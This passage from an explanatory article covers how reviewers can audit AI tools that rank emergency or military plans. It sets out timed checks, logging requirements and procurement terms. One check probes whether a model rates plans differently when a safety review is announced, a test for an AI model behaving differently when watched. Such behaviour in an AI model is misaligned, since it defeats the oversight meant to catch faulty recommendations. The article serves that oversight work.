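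Newer proposals have less evidence behind them. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest building such tools on formal models of argument so that users can contest the evidence, but they present a research agenda without an experiment. Atkinson's *Decision-Forcing Under Generative Coherence* (2026) describes a wargame in which the AI writes the story and its consequences but may not recommend actions or rank options. Three undergraduate groups tried a version about business start-ups for five weeks and reported learning "a little". The trial shows that such a game is playable, but not that it improves decisions.

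A tool that doesn't rank plans still needs an audit, because something determines which plans and evidence it shows. In the house-price study, the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price band, and everyone in that condition who explained their choice followed the evidence.

### Minutes, hours or days

The times in this table are rough estimates for a problem the size of the flood, with a spreadsheet or script ready.

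| Check | Access needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight change that flips the top two plans | Scores and declared weights | Minutes |
| Share of weightings that favour each plan | Scores | Minutes |
| Dropping the most influential records | Records, data weights and scoring formula | Minutes to hours |
| Removing a source or changing a fact | Source list, repeated queries | Under an hour |
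| Rating invented plans to estimate a model's weights | Repeated queries, frozen model version | Hours |
| Comparing several models | The same documents, access to other models | Hours |
| Wargaming the top two plans | People who know the ground | Half a day to several days |

Preparing the documents and reading the results usually take longer than running the requests. At ten seconds per answer, the 160 requests for the invented plans, with and without an announced safety review, take 27 minutes when run one after another.

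Several of the slower checks examine the tool rather than tonight's plans, so the staff can run them before the flood season. They can estimate the model's weights, compare it with other models, and plant a few errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The mayor can also say in advance which trade-offs she would accept. The test results hold only while the model, the prompt and the document format stay the same, so it is important to use a frozen version of the tool.

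At midnight, the officer can start with the engineer's estimate of the travel time. She then runs the break-even calculations for the weights and the speed score to decide whether to go ahead or call the mayor or the engineer first.

Lack of access can limit the reviewer more than lack of time. If the vendor shows only the order of the plans, she can't do the first two checks, and if she can't query the model repeatedly, she can't test its behaviour either. She would then have to rely on outside facts and on people who know the valley.

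Some decisions allow more time than the flood did. CSET notes that the U.S. military plans its daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline, which AI could shorten. Even if the timeline shrank to half a day, reviewers would have time for an hour of checks, provided the new schedule reserved it.

### What to keep for a later audit

An auditor who arrives a month after the flood can repeat the checks only if the staff saved the material. The record should include:

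- the full prompt and every document or data record the tool used, with its origin and time;
- the exact version of the model and software, the settings, and the answers from every run, since the vendor may retire that version;
- the criterion weights, the data weights where the tool has them, the ends of each scale, and any other rule that changes a score;
- every plan the tool generated, including the rejected ones, with its scores and the reason for dropping it;
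- the name of the person who approved each priority, and what that person saw at the time;
- the reviewer's estimates from before the ranking appeared, the checks that followed, and the time between display and approval.

The entry "mayor approved weights" is too vague. A better one gives the time and the exact trade-off she accepted between plans A and B. The time between display and approval is useful because a reviewer who approved a long list in two minutes can't have checked much of it.

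The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require this record for plan recommenders. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive covers weapons systems but not tools that present ranked courses of action. They recommend that the Pentagon add logging, along with purchasing standards that could require readable reasoning and a statement of what the vendor can't explain. Section 1533 of the fiscal year 2026 defence authorisation act provides for a standard framework for assessing AI models, but a Pentagon team still had to develop it at the time of their memo.

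A town or command that is now buying a tool can use the contract to require the vendor to export the scores and rejected plans, keep a fixed model version available for an agreed period, and allow enough repeated queries to test it.
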